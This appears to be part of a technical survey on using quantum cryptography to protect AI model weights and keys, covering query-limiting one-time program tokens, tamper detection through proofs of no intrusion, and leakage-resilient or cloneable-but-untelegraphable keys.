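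Delivering a token normally requires a quantum link. Gunn and Movassagh mention an alternative in which the owner uses only ordinary messages to guide the user's quantum computer through preparing the token, but they consider it too complex for near-term machines. One-shot signatures, which Ryan Amos and colleagues introduced in 2020, also avoid the link. Users create the quantum signing key and the matching public key themselves, but can sign only one message with each pair. The owner would then only have to approve the public key.

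### Why the replies have to be unpredictable

Gunn and Movassagh prove security with a game. The attacker gets one token and can query the published program, even in superposition, but cannot look inside it. The attacker submits an input, and a referee runs the program and reads the complete reply. The attacker then submits a second input and wins if the program returns a different valid reply. Any efficient attacker has at most a negligible chance of winning if the model's reply to every prompt has high min-entropy. A reply has min-entropy τ if its most likely wording has probability 2^−τ.

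This condition is necessary because an attacker can run the program on the whole superposition of 1100, 0110 and 1010 without measuring the token first. Each signature gives a different hash, and if the replies are varied enough, each hash gives a different reply. Reading the reply then singles out one signature, as measuring the token would. Gunn and Movassagh prove that an attacker who makes q queries can tell these two cases apart with an advantage of at most about q³/2^τ. For a trillion queries and τ = 200, that is roughly 1 in 10²⁴. A 200-word reply has this much min-entropy, 200 bits, if the model never gives any word a probability above one half.

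If the program has only one possible reply to each prompt, reading the reply gives no information about the signature, so the token stays intact. The user can then run the computation backwards to clear the workspace and start again with another prompt. *Quantum one-time programs* (Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila, 2012) showed that this rewinding attack defeats any one-time scheme for deterministic programs that relies on quantum states alone, even with computational assumptions. The only exceptions are functions that a single answer reveals completely, such as one that adds a secret number to its input.

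Copy protection relies on the same effect, so a vendor using it would make the model's random choices depend only on the prompt. Gunn and Movassagh make these choices depend on the signature as well, so that reading a reply damages the token.

The rewinding attack works on a model with zero-temperature decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. It also works on classifiers and on yes-or-no questions with a settled answer. In all these cases, a user can run any number of prompts with one token. However, the user has to run the entire obfuscated model on an error-corrected quantum computer. Until someone builds a machine that can do this, a token might ration a deterministic model in practice, although the theorem does not cover that case.

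### Reading part of a reply

If an owner adds a random number to each reply to meet the min-entropy condition, a user could still read the reply and leave the number unmeasured. Gupte, Liu and colleagues, who independently found nearly the same construction, give an extreme example in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024). Every output of their function includes random-looking bits. On the input 0, the rest of the output is a secret string a, and on the input a, it is a key that determines the whole function. The user runs the program on 0, reads only a, rewinds the program, and runs it on a to get the key. Gunn and Movassagh's theorem doesn't rule this out, because their referee always reads the complete output.

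Many replies from language models are partly predictable in this way. A model that solves an equation may word the solution differently each time but almost always reach the same number. A user with a large enough quantum computer could read the number without reading the wording, and so reuse a single token for many equations.

*On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works even when replies are unpredictable. It uses one token to estimate output statistics for many prompts, such as how often a particular bit is 0. The attacker needs a way to recognise when the token has returned to its original state, which the existing schemes can provide because their programs reject invalid signatures. The attack doesn't help anyone forge signatures, but against a language model it could presumably estimate how often a reply begins with a given word.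 These estimates would approximate the scores that a vendor hides by returning only text, and the extraction algorithm of Golowich and colleagues needs such scores.

Gupte and colleagues (2024) define security in a way that accounts for rewinding. They compare the token with an ideal box that holds its random choices for every prompt in superposition. When a user reads an unpredictable reply, the choice for that prompt collapses, and the box stops answering other prompts. If the user undoes the run, or if the reply was predictable anyway, nothing collapses and the box continues to answer. They prove in an oracle model that, for any program, their tokens give the user no more than this box would. This guarantee limits the user to one answer from a truly random function but sets no limit for a deterministic one. A language model falls somewhere in between.

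They prove one-time security with code instead of an oracle only for certain cryptographic tasks, including pseudorandom functions and signatures. They also adapt Ananth and La Placa's counterexample to show that some programs, even ones with highly random outputs, can't be protected by any scheme.

Copy protection has a best-possible method, but the 2026 paper by Gupte and colleagues shows that one-time programs have none, assuming that quantum computers cannot solve certain problems about comparing probability distributions. An owner can perfectly protect a program that ignores its input by running it once and handing over the result. But nobody can efficiently tell from the code of every program whether it ignores its input, so no general method can match the best scheme for each program. The paper also gives a method that, in an oracle model, is the best among schemes whose tokens users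 can test.

### The published program still contains the weights

The token limits how often someone can run the published program, but it does not hide the program's contents. Gunn and Movassagh's proof assumes ideal obfuscation, and they suggest using a candidate indistinguishability obfuscator in its place. No existing obfuscator is efficient enough to use on a large neural network. Without obfuscation, a user can read the weights in the code, delete the signature check and run the model as many times as they like.

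If obfuscation did work, tokens would have an advantage over copy protection. A thief who copied the published program would get no new replies from it, and a thief who also stole 10,000 tokens would get about 10,000, apart from what rewinding allows. A distillation campaign as large as the one Anthropic counted would use up 16 million tokens. A competitor could still buy that many, but the owner would control the supply. (A company that runs its model on its own servers can already count queries without quantum hardware.)

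### Using a hardware box instead of obfuscation

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's original design used a hypothetical device called a one-time memory, which holds two strings, reveals whichever one the user chooses, and erases the other. The owner turns the program into a garbled circuit and, for each input bit, stores two keys in a separate one-time memory. The user can get only one key per bit, which is enough to run the circuit on a single input. This works for deterministic programs too, and Broadbent and colleagues extended it to quantum programs.

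However, each garbled circuit can safely run only once. At about 140 logic gates per 8-bit multiplication and 32 bytes per gate, a trillion-weight model would need a new circuit of more than four petabytes for every word it generated. Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution*, also note that it is unclear how to build the memories securely from classical parts. The device has to record that it has been used, and an attacker may be able to reset that record.

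Broadbent, Gharibian and Zhou (2018), in *Towards Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware*, use qubits so that their box can be stateless, meaning that it keeps no record of earlier queries. The user receives n qubits, each in one of Wiesner's four banknote states, and a box that holds two secret bits and a description of the qubits. To get the first secret, the user measures all the qubits in the standard basis and enters the results. The box checks only the results for qubits that the sender prepared in that basis, and releases the secret if they are right. The second secret works the same way with the Hadamard basis. Measuring the qubits to get one secret disturbs those that the box checks for the other.

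An attacker can instead measure every qubit in a basis halfway between the two. Each result is then right with probability 0.854 whichever basis the sender used, so the same list of results passes both checks with probability 0.854ⁿ. Broadbent and colleagues prove that an attacker who makes m queries to the box succeeds with probability at most about 2^(2m − 0.228n). With 1,000 qubits, this bound is about 2⁻¹²⁸ for 50 queries, but it is useless from 114 queries onward. This gap is serious because a box that doesn't count queries cannot limit them. Broadbent and colleagues conjecture that the scheme withstands far more queries than they can prove.

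*Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware, Random Access Codes* (Stambler, 2025) gives a scheme for any realistic number of queries. Each qubit encodes one bit from each of two secret strings, and the user can read either bit with 85.4% accuracy. The box releases a message if at least 85% of the corresponding string is right. An attacker who has passed one check can get at most about 82% of the other string right. The proof relies on a bound that Stambler supported with numerical searches but did not prove. Because the margin between 85.4% and 85% is so thin, honest users would need about 95,000 qubits to pass 99.9% of the time, and an error rate above half a percent per qubit would usually make them fail. Stambler credits Amit Behera, Or Sattath and Uriel Shinar with an earlier scheme that tolerates noise and many queries.

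A box could also hold the whole model, which would remove the need for garbled circuits. In *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement*, Stambler (2025) describes a design in which the user signs each bit of the input with a separate token, and the box runs the program only if all the signatures are valid. The box could be a processor with confidential computing, custom hardware or a trusted third party. The design also avoids storing qubits for long periods. At each step, the user can either get an answer or exchange the current one-time program for a fresh one.

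Deterministic models are safe in such a box because it accepts only ordinary bits. The user has to measure the token before using the box, so there is no superposition to rewind. Broadbent and colleagues prove that without this restriction, a user could break any scheme of this kind by querying the box in superposition and running it backwards.

The qubits protect against resetting and replay because restoring the box's memory to an earlier state does not restore qubits that the user has already measured. An ordinary box could count its uses, but an attacker who restored its memory would also restore the counter. Stambler's paper on random access codes cites replay attacks that researchers have carried out on trusted hardware.

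The secrecy of the weights still depends entirely on the box. An attacker who reads the weights out of its memory can run the model without tokens. Stambler (2026) notes in *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* that researchers have found vulnerabilities in hardware tokens. If the box already hides the weights reliably, the quantum tokens add only a usage count that nobody can reset.

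Stambler's 2026 paper proposes one-time memories that need no box. They combine Wiesner's states with a simple form of obfuscation, which only has to hide a check that certain bits match. The scheme assumes that the attacker's quantum computer can run only a limited number of steps between queries to a hash function. Stambler proves the scheme secure against attackers who make only classical queries to that function, and conjectures that it is also secure against those who make quantum queries. Running a model with these memories would still require the enormous garbled circuits.

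### Laboratory demonstrations

*Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs* (Roehsner, Kettlewell and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated small one-time programs using single photons. It avoided the impossibility result by allowing some wrong answers. One photon encodes a logic gate with a single input bit. The user measures it in the standard basis for input 0 or the Hadamard basis for input 1, and the result is right with probability 85.4%. A gate with two input bits takes two or three photons and should be right 75% of the time. The team tested all 16 such gates on all four inputs and measured success rates close to that.

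The equipment was slow because the receiver detected a photon only about 4% of the times that the sender's switch opened. Each photon took 1.4 seconds on average, and each two-input gate took about three to four seconds. The team used the gates to compare two four-bit numbers and also demonstrated one-time delegation of a digital signature.

The errors rule out this method for large programs. In a chain of ten gates where each result depends on the previous one, the final answer would be right about 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Gupte and colleagues also point out that the scheme has no formal security definition and seems to assume that attackers measure the photons along the way instead of processing them together.

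The 2025 paper *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC₀ Adversaries* mentions another experiment, which used pairs of entangled qubits. Neither experiment used subspace states, which entangle many qubits and are much harder to prepare. Gunn and Movassagh propose their own scheme as a candidate for demonstration on small, noisy quantum computers or early error-corrected ones.

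## Detecting that stored weights or keys have been stolen

Copying a file of ordinary bits leaves the original unchanged, so examining a weight file cannot show whether a thief has copied it. Owners can only watch for signs around the file, such as unusual logins or large transfers, and a careful thief may leave none. Goyal and Raizes (2025) note in *Proofs of No Intrusion* that all 50 US states require companies to notify people promptly when a breach affects their personal information, but that such laws are hard to enforce because no classical test can reliably detect that data has been stolen.

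Quantum storage can make the theft of data detectable. Extracting information from an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it, which Lord calls the information-disturbance principle. An owner who has a secret description of the state can check for the disturbance. In early versions of this idea, the recipient checked once, when opening the message. The newest versions let an owner run a test every day and keep the data.

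### Seals, deletion certificates and returned programs

In Gottesman's tamper-evident encryption (2003), the recipient decrypts a quantum ciphertext to get a message and a verdict, accept or reject. If the verdict is accept, an eavesdropper who handled the ciphertext in transit learns nothing about the message, even if the key leaks later. In *Relating Quantum Tamper-Evident Encryption to Other Cryptographic Notions*, Lord (2024) proves that every tamper-evident scheme must also hide the message from people without the key. If the ciphertexts for two messages were easy to tell apart without the key, an eavesdropper could do so with a measurement that barely disturbs the ciphertext. The recipient would almost never notice, so the scheme would not be tamper-evident.

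Lord also analyses a hybrid similar to what a weight file would need. The sender encrypts the message with a classical one-time pad and puts only the pad in a tamper-evident ciphertext. Eavesdropping on the pad is detectable, but an attacker can still flip chosen bits of the encrypted message without being detected. An owner who stored weights this way would also need an ordinary authentication code to stop a saboteur from altering the model undetected.

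*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019), by Broadbent and Islam, describes a scheme that lets the holder of a ciphertext prove that they have destroyed it. The proof is an ordinary string, whereas an earlier scheme by Dominique Unruh required the holder to send back the quantum ciphertext. Later versions use coset states. The sender masks the message with information about the shift s′, which the holder can find only by measuring in the Hadamard basis. To delete the message, the holder measures in the standard basis instead and sends the result, a string in A + s, as a certificate. That measurement destroys the information about s′, so the holder can no longer read the message even with the decryption key.

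A hosting company that had stored an encrypted backup of a model could give its client such a certificate at the end of the contract. A certificate from a licensee who had run the model would not be useful, because the guarantee covers only people who get the decryption key after deleting the ciphertext, and the licensee has already held the decrypted weights.

Secure software leasing does something similar for programs. The customer returns a quantum program at the end of the lease, and if it passes the vendor's check, the customer has not kept a working copy. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* distinguishes certified deletion, which revokes access to data, from key leasing, which revokes the ability to compute a function. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) shows that the vendor of a leased decryption key can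 do the check without quantum hardware, by exchanging classical messages with the customer, if learning with errors is hard. But the check uses up the key, so a vendor cannot check for theft halfway through a lease without ending it.

*Unbounded Leakage-Resilience and Leakage-Detection in a Quantum World* (Çakan, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check stored data for leaks without destroying it. The server computes the deletion certificate in superposition, checks that it is valid, and runs the computation backwards. With a coset state, this means checking that the qubits hold some string in A + s without finding out which one. An intact state passes with certainty, so the check does not disturb it. If the server can produce a valid certificate, nobody else can have a usable copy. However, the server runs the test itself, so a hacker who controls it could falsely report that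 the test had passed. A client running the test independently would need a quantum computer and a quantum link.

### A test that leaves the data in place

A proof of no intrusion removes that requirement. A client with an ordinary computer tests the quantum server over an ordinary network, and the data survive. Goyal and Raizes define security with a game:

1. The client encrypts a random message and gives the ciphertext to the server.
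2. The client tests the server any number of times. If the server fails once, the attackers lose.
3. A hacker breaks in, and the attackers divide the contents of the server's memory between the hacker and the server.
4. The client tests the server one last time. The hacker, who can no longer communicate with the server, receives the decryption key and the client's secret test key.
5. The attackers win if the server passes and the hacker names the message.

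Goyal and Raizes prove that the attackers' chance of winning is negligible if the server uses only efficient computation and the hacker does too during the break-in. The hacker may have unlimited computing power afterwards. Since the server counts as one of the attackers, the guarantee also covers an operator who helps the hacker during the break-in.

The four-bit coset state used earlier, with A = {0000, 1100, 0110, 1010}, s = 0001 and s′ = 1000, shows how the test works:

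½(|0001⟩ − |1101⟩ + |0111⟩ − |1011⟩).

The client hides a two-bit message with a mask. The strings 1100 and 0110 generate A, and the mask has one bit for each, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in common with s′ and 0 otherwise. The string 1100 shares one and 0110 shares none, so the mask is 10. If the message is 01, the client uses an ordinary cipher to encrypt 01 ⊕ 10 = 11 and a description of A, then stores the ciphertext with the coset state. Someone with the decryption key recovers A and 11, then measures the qubits in the Hadamard basis. The result might be 0110, but any string in A⊥ + s′ gives the same mask, 10.

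Asking the server for a string in A + s would destroy the mask. The client therefore asks for such a string hidden under a random one:

1. The client picks a random larger subspace T that contains A. Here, let T be the eight strings with an even number of 1s. All four strings in A + s have an odd number of 1s.
2. The client guides the server through preparing a second coset state, for T, with random shifts r and r′ that only the client learns. Suppose r = 0100 and r′ = 0010.
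3. The server adds the stored qubits to the new ones with CNOT gates, each of which flips a new qubit if the matching stored qubit is 1. It measures the new qubits in the standard basis and sends the client the result, say 1010.
4. The client adds r and gets 1110. This has an odd number of 1s, so the server passes.

A server that had lost its state could guess correctly half the time in this small example. In the full scheme, with n qubits, T has dimension n/2 and a blind guess passes with probability 2^(−n/2).

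The measurement is harmless because adding any of the four stored strings to the strings in T + r gives the same set of eight. The result 1010 therefore gives no information about which stored string contributed to it. The only lasting change is to the signs. The shift s′ becomes s′ + r′ = 1010, and the stored state becomes

½(|0001⟩ − |1101⟩ − |0111⟩ + |1011⟩).

This would change the mask if it were not corrected, so the client sends r′ to the server under fully homomorphic encryption, and the server adds it to an encrypted running total that it cannot read. When someone later decrypts the message, the Hadamard measurement might give 0100. Adding the correction 0010 gives 0110, and the mask is 10 as before. The client can repeat the test any number of times.

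Homomorphic encryption also makes the second step possible. The client sends an encrypted description of T, and the server prepares the superposition without decrypting it. The resulting state has random shifts, which the server holds only in encrypted form and sends to the client. T must stay hidden because a server that learned it in two different tests could work out A and then copy the coset state. For example, if the second T consisted of the strings ending in 0, the strings common to both Ts would be exactly 0000, 1100, 0110 and 1010. Suitable homomorphic encryption exists if learning with errors is hard, so this test does not need obfuscation.

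The security proof uses the same arithmetic. It runs an altered test that the server cannot distinguish from a real one, and combines the answer with another coset to get a string in A + s. If the hacker could recover the message at the same time, the message would give a string in A⊥ + s′, and no attack on a coset state can produce both. This argument loses part of the success probability, so the theorem guarantees only that the hacker cannot recover the whole random message. Kalai, Khurana and Raizes (2026) note in *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it* that a general conversion also prevents the hacker from learning even a single bit, if one treats a hash function as an ideal random function.

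In Goyal and Raizes's scheme, the client still needs quantum equipment once, to upload the ciphertext. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) removes this requirement too, again assuming that learning with errors is hard. The client can also retrieve the message and delete it from the server in one step, so that a later leak of the decryption key does no harm. In exchange, the client probably has to give up protection against attackers with unlimited computing power, because the ordinary messages exchanged during the upload determine the quantum state.

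### Testing decryption keys and signing tokens

Goyal and Raizes extend the idea to quantum objects that a server uses, not just stores. For a copy-protected decryption key, the client encrypts a random message and asks the server to decrypt it. If the server succeeds, nobody separated from it can also have a working key. For signature tokens, which are themselves coset states, the owner could ask for a signature, but that would use up the token. A proof of no intrusion checks that the customer still has the token without using it up. A developer who had issued thousands of tokens for a model could use this to check the unused ones for theft.

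Both extensions assume indistinguishability obfuscation that resists quantum computers. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* offers a way to avoid obfuscation for decryption keys. Its method starts from a leased key, has the client and server run the return check jointly, and then gives the key back to the server. This is secure only if the leasing scheme withstands attackers who can submit keys for checking and get them back. The paper's example scheme has a published proof only for checks that do not return the key, so the result remains conditional.

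### A daily test for an encrypted model

These papers are about stored data in general, not AI models, but an owner could apply the main theorem to weights through the hybrid described earlier. An ordinary cipher encrypts the weight file under a 256-bit key k, and a quantum server stores k encrypted under a coset state. Goyal and Raizes's scheme hides n/3 bits in n qubits, so k needs 768 qubits. The owner keeps the key that decrypts k somewhere else, along with a short secret seed for testing the server, and runs the test every midnight.

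If a thief copied the weights from the training cluster before the owner encrypted them, the server still passes the test every night, because the test checks only what has happened to the 768 qubits since the owner prepared them.

Suppose a thief without the decryption key breaks into the server while k is in storage. If the thief takes the qubits, or measures them to learn the mask, the server will almost certainly fail the next test. If the thief copies only the encrypted weight file and the other ordinary data, the server will pass. That result is correct as far as k is concerned, because the thief could not recover k from those data even with the decryption key.

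A thief who already has the decryption key can steal k undetected. The key reveals A, which lets the thief copy the coset state without disturbing it. In the security game, the hacker gets the decryption key only after the break-in, so the theorem does not cover this thief or an employee with permission to decrypt.

Using the model causes the same problem, because decryption turns k into ordinary bits and can leave the coset state intact. The server would then keep passing its nightly test even if copies of k were circulating, so a long record of passes would not show that k had stayed secret.

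The interval between tests also matters. If the owner tests every midnight and a test passes, anything a thief has carried off since the owner stored k is useless for finding k, even if the decryption key leaks the next morning. But a thief who breaks in at 1 a.m. has 23 hours before the next test, and if they obtain the decryption key in that time, they can read k before anyone knows something is wrong. Testing every hour would shorten this delay but not remove it.

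The game also forbids contact between the hacker and the server during the final test. Without that restriction, a thief could take the qubits and leave software on the server that forwards the client's messages. The thief would run the test on the stolen qubits and send valid answers back through the server. The client sees only those answers, so the test would pass. To rule this out, the owner would need another way to know where the qubits are.

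A pass does not prove that k still exists. If someone measures the coset state in the standard basis and gets 0111, the server can use that ordinary string to pass every later test, even though the mask is lost. The owner therefore needs another copy of k or of the weights, but a thief could copy a classical backup without detection.

Combining the theorem with an ordinary cipher also leaves a gap in the proof. The theorem assumes that the attackers have no other information about the random message, but here they may have a terabyte of data encrypted under k. With unlimited computing power they could find k by trying every possibility, so the theorem's protection against such attackers does not carry over to the model. Protection against realistic attackers is plausible, but Goyal and Raizes do not prove it for this design.

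### False alarms

In the security game, one failed test counts as theft. On real hardware, a failure could also mean that a qubit decayed. In the 768-qubit scheme, the client checks 384 parities at once, and a single flipped bit almost always changes some of them. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 1% over a year of nightly tests would require each qubit's chance of a bit flip to be below about 1 in 28 million per day.

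Errors in the signs are harder to notice because the test checks only the standard basis. A sign error does not make the test fail, but it changes the mask, so the server could pass for months and the owner would then recover the wrong key. Only an error-corrected memory would prevent this.

The theorem assumes that the client stops at the first failed test, so attackers never learn anything from a rejection. A client who repeated the test in case the failure was a glitch would let attackers learn from a series of verdicts, much as the bank does in the adaptive attack on Wiesner's money.

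An attacker can also deliberately trigger false alarms. Kitagawa, Nishimaki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* that in earlier schemes, decrypting a maliciously constructed ciphertext can destroy a quantum decryption key. A competitor could send such a ciphertext to a server, and the next test would fail although nobody had stolen anything. The paper constructs leased and copy-protected keys that survive any ciphertext, and only the copy-protected version needs obfuscation.

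### Acting on an alarm

Lord stresses that detecting eavesdropping does not prevent it, and that whoever receives the alarm has to respond. In Goyal and Raizes's scheme, the client receives the alarm, because the test requires a secret key. The *Quantum Cat* paper describes a version in which the owner publishes part of the test key so that anyone can run the test. A regulator or an insurer could then check a developer's storage without taking the developer's word. However, the proof guarantees that the state survives the test only if the tester follows the protocol. The paper leaves protection against dishonest testers to future work, so a developer would have good reason to restrict who may run the test.

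If the alarm comes while the decryption key is still safe, the owner can destroy that key. The stolen qubits are then useless, and so is the encrypted weight file unless someone breaks the cipher. The owner also loses this copy of k and has to encrypt the weights again from another copy of the weights. If the thief already has the decryption key, the alarm comes too late, because nothing in the scheme can recall or disable a stolen model.

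A second custodian could make passing the test a condition for access. The owner splits k into two random-looking strings, stores one under the coset state and gives the other to the custodian, who releases it only after the server passes a test. If a thief who no longer has any connection to the server took enough from it earlier to recover the first string, the test fails and the custodian withholds the second. If the test passes, the thief can't recover the first string, so what they took is useless. This is an inference from the theorem, and it relies on the custodian following the rule. The scheme also leaves a short gap between the test and the release.

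Two custodians could get much of this protection without quantum hardware. Each holds one of the two strings, and every day they add the same new random string to both and erase the old versions. The new strings still combine to give k, but Monday's copy of one is useless with Tuesday's copy of the other, so a thief would have to copy both on the same day. However, the custodians would not find out if someone copied one of the strings, and they would have to trust each other to erase the old ones.

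## Keeping a quantum key from leaving over a classical network

A proof of no intrusion reveals a theft only after it has happened, but quantum keys might also prevent one common kind of theft. Most intruders reach a data centre remotely, over a network that carries only ordinary bits. They can copy any file this way, but to take a quantum state they must telegraph it, which means turning it into bits that can be used to rebuild it elsewhere. Nehoran and Zhandry (2023), in *A Computational Separation Between Quantum No-cloning and No-telegraphing*, suggest that a server could measure everything it sends out, so that no quantum state can leave intact.

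### Telegraphing and cloning

In telegraphing, the sender and receiver must not share entangled qubits beforehand. If they did, they could use teleportation, which moves a qubit by using up one entangled pair and sending two ordinary bits.

Anyone who can telegraph a state can clone it by copying the bits and rebuilding the state twice. The converse follows from the overlap argument for the no-cloning theorem. If a machine can perfectly copy every state in a set, some measurement can tell those states apart, so the sender can identify the state and send a classical label that tells the receiver which state to rebuild. With unlimited computing power, cloning and telegraphing are therefore possible for exactly the same sets of states.

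The measurement that identifies the state may be infeasible with realistic computing power. The sender could instead clone the state many times and measure the copies to work out a description, but the number of copies and the length of the description both grow exponentially with the number of qubits (Çakan, Goyal and Shmueli, 2025, *Public-Key Quantum Fire and Key-Fire From Classical Oracles*). An efficient process might therefore be able to clone a state but not telegraph it.

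Nehoran and Zhandry found such states using a random function with far fewer outputs than inputs. For each output z, they take the equal superposition of all the inputs that give z. If those inputs were 001, 010, 100 and 111, the state would be

½(|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩ + |111⟩).

Measuring two copies would usually give two different inputs with the same output. Finding two such inputs is infeasible for a large random function, so no efficient attacker can clone these states unaided. Nehoran and Zhandry then gave everyone an ideal black box that clones any of these states in one step. The box needs a valid state, so it doesn't help a receiver who has only a string. They proved that no efficient receiver can rebuild the state from the string, even if the sender has unlimited computing power.

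### Leaking any number of bits

For a key, it is not enough that nobody can rebuild the exact state, because a thief might extract bits that do the same job. Leakage resilience rules this out too. Çakan and Goyal, in *Unbounded Leakage-Resilient Encryption and Signatures*, define it with a game:

1. A server holds a quantum key. The attacker chooses a measurement, the server performs it on the key, and the attacker receives the result as ordinary bits.
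2. The attacker repeats this any number of times, choosing each measurement in light of earlier results.
3. The attacker loses contact with the key and receives a challenge, such as a new ciphertext to decrypt or a new message to sign.

The key is secure if the attacker does at most negligibly better than someone who never had access to the key. A quantum key can stay secure even when the leak is far longer than the key, whereas a classical key can stay secure only when the leak is shorter, since otherwise the attacker can leak the whole key.

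Çakan and colleagues proved in the plain model that such decryption and signing keys exist, assuming one-way functions, the hardness of learning with errors and a quantum-resistant obfuscator with subexponential security. The version published in 2024 covers many rounds of leakage.

The proof relies on copy protection. If leaked bits were enough to decrypt, the thief could copy them for Bob and Charlie, and both would win the piracy game. This argument fails for yes-or-no challenges. If the leaked bits let each of them answer correctly 70% of the time, both might be right only 49% of the time, which is below the 50% that the piracy game already allows. The proof therefore first handles long random messages, which Bob and Charlie have almost no chance of both recovering. To encrypt a real bit, the sender encrypts a random message and masks the bit with the parity of a randomly chosen part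 of that message.

Copy protection does not by itself stop an intruder who can exchange messages with an accomplice outside. Nehoran and Zhandry mention forms of quantum money that cannot be cloned but can be sent over a classical line. The recipient sends a message first, the payer's note is destroyed in producing the reply, and the recipient ends up with a new note. *Untelegraphable Encryption and its Applications* (Champion, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence that unclonability does not imply security against such exchanges. Each copy-protected key therefore needs its own proof that it cannot be leaked this way.

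Stored ciphertexts are easier to protect than keys. Çakan and Goyal build leakage-resilient ciphertexts from ordinary encryption and Wiesner's banknote states, without obfuscation. Even with unlimited computing power, an attacker who measures n of these qubits over any number of rounds and later learns the bases has at most about a 2^(−0.11n) chance of recovering all n encoded bits. For 1,000 qubits, that is roughly 1 in 10³⁴. An owner could store the key k of an encrypted weight file in such a ciphertext. An intruder could then spend months on the storage server without recording anything that would reveal k if the ciphertext's decryption key leaked later.

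All these guarantees fail if the intruder has a good enough quantum connection, because the intruder can then send out the whole key intact. *Public Key Encryption Secure Against Quantum Leakage* (Cakan, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a key that tolerates any amount of classical leakage plus a quantum leak of less than 5.7% of the key's size. For a 1,000-qubit key, that is at most 56 qubits.

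Measuring outgoing traffic also doesn't prevent teleportation, which sends only ordinary bits. With 768 entangled pairs in place, an intruder could move the 768-qubit ciphertext from the nightly theft test by sending 192 bytes. The owner would have to block incoming entangled qubits as well as outgoing quantum states.

### Keys that can spread but not leave

A server that decrypts heavy traffic needs to share the work among many processors. It cannot duplicate a copy-protected key, so it would have to store enough separately issued keys for its busiest hour. Nehoran and Zhandry proposed keys that their holder can clone but cannot telegraph, meaning send as classical information. The server could then keep one key, copy it when traffic rises and discard the extras afterwards. Nehoran and Zhandry compare this with big-key cryptography, a classical approach that makes a key so large that sending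 it out is slow or conspicuous. With that approach, honest servers also have to store and read the large key.

Nehoran and Zhandry call the security goal protection against exfiltration, which Çakan, Goyal and Shmueli consider essentially the same as leakage resilience with a single outgoing message. Nehoran and Zhandry's design uses witness encryption, which lets a sender encrypt a message so that anyone with a valid quantum state can decrypt it. Witness encryption requires actual code for checking the state, but the states they had constructed relied on an ideal black box. Their theorem therefore showed how to build the keys only if someone could find suitable states that didn't rely on a black box.

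Cryptographers call states that can be cloned but not telegraphed quantum fire, and each such state a flame. Çakan, Goyal and Shmueli gave the first construction with a proof relative to a classical oracle. It uses one-shot signatures, whose quantum signing keys can each sign only one message. Their basic flame is a superposition of all possible public keys, each paired with its signing key. Preparing one requires answers from an oracle, which they lock behind two passwords:

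- One black box takes a valid signature on 0 and a query z, and returns a password for z.
- Another takes a valid signature on 1 and the same query, and returns a different password.
- A third answers the query if it receives both passwords for the same public key.

The holder of a flame signs 0 in superposition, collects the password and undoes the signature, then does the same with 1. The signature can be undone because every valid signature of the same bit gives the same password. With both passwords, the holder can get the oracle's answers and prepare another flame, leaving the original intact.

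A receiver who has only a string cannot do this, because nobody can produce signatures on both 0 and 1 under the same public key. The sender could look up the answers to some queries and send them to the receiver, but preparing a flame takes queries in superposition over a vast number of values, and a realistic sender can look up only a few.

Key-fire extends the idea to flames that also work as keys, for instance to sign messages or decrypt files. Çakan and colleagues prove that, relative to a classical oracle, key-fire exists for every unlearnable function and resists interactive leakage. The proof needs no computational assumptions and doesn't limit the length of the leaked messages. They also suggest copying flames regularly to preserve them, much as a computer's main memory constantly rewrites its contents.

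In practice, obfuscated code would have to replace the oracle. Çakan and colleagues consider it plausible that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions would be enough for this, but they have no proof. The replacement cannot work for every unlearnable function, because for some of them Ananth and La Placa's attack recovers ordinary code, which an intruder could send out.

In September 2026, Casper, Nehoran and Sattath published *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model*, the first quantum fire scheme with a proof that applies to actual code. Each flame is a one-shot signing key. To clone it, the holder creates two new key pairs and signs both public keys with the old key. This uses up the old key. Each new flame carries the chain of signatures that links it to the original serial number. Twenty rounds of copying would turn one flame into about a million.

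The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a string allowed a receiver to build a valid flame after at most 20 rounds of copying. Anyone could run that receiver about a million times, producing more flames than the family tree has end points. Two flames would then share a public key, and whoever held them could sign two different messages, which one-shot signatures prevent.

However, an accomplice outside can create a key pair and send the public key to an intruder on the server. The intruder signs it with the flame and returns the signature chain. The accomplice then has a valid flame, although only ordinary bits have crossed the network. Casper and colleagues present this as a useful feature, but it means their scheme can't stop ordinary network intruders, who can send messages in both directions. It would stop only one-way leaks, such as a recording of a machine's power use. The construction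 proved secure relative to an oracle withstands both one-way leaks and two-way communication.

For a fleet of servers, separately issued keys may therefore be better than quantum fire for now. Çakan and colleagues extend the security of leakage-resilient decryption keys to the multi-copy setting, where an attacker holds many keys at once.

Fire also makes physical theft easier, because an insider with a portable quantum memory could clone a flame, leave the original running and walk out with the copy. Chatterjee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Fire with Delegated Cloning*, try to limit this by making flames that can be cloned only with a separate key. In one version, the cloning key is a reusable quantum state called a torch. They prove, relative to a classical oracle, that an attacker with m torches cannot enable more than m separated people to clone new flames. They have not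 extended this result to key-fire, so it does not yet cover flames that sign or decrypt.

### When the intruder can use the key on the spot

Suppose a data centre stores an encrypted weight file and holds the decryption key as a leakage-resilient quantum state. An intruder who controls the server can make it decrypt the file and then send out the weights, without taking the key. In the hybrid design, an intruder who already has the encrypted file needs to send out only k. This does not count as a break in the leakage game, because the challenge arrives only after the attacker can no longer interact with the key.

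The guarantee is therefore useful for keys that will still be in use after the intruder loses access. For example, a developer might use a quantum signing key to approve software updates for the machines that run its models. An intruder could sign malicious updates while inside, and those signatures would remain valid, but the intruder could not sign new ones after losing access. An intruder who copied a classical key could keep signing until the developer replaced it everywhere.

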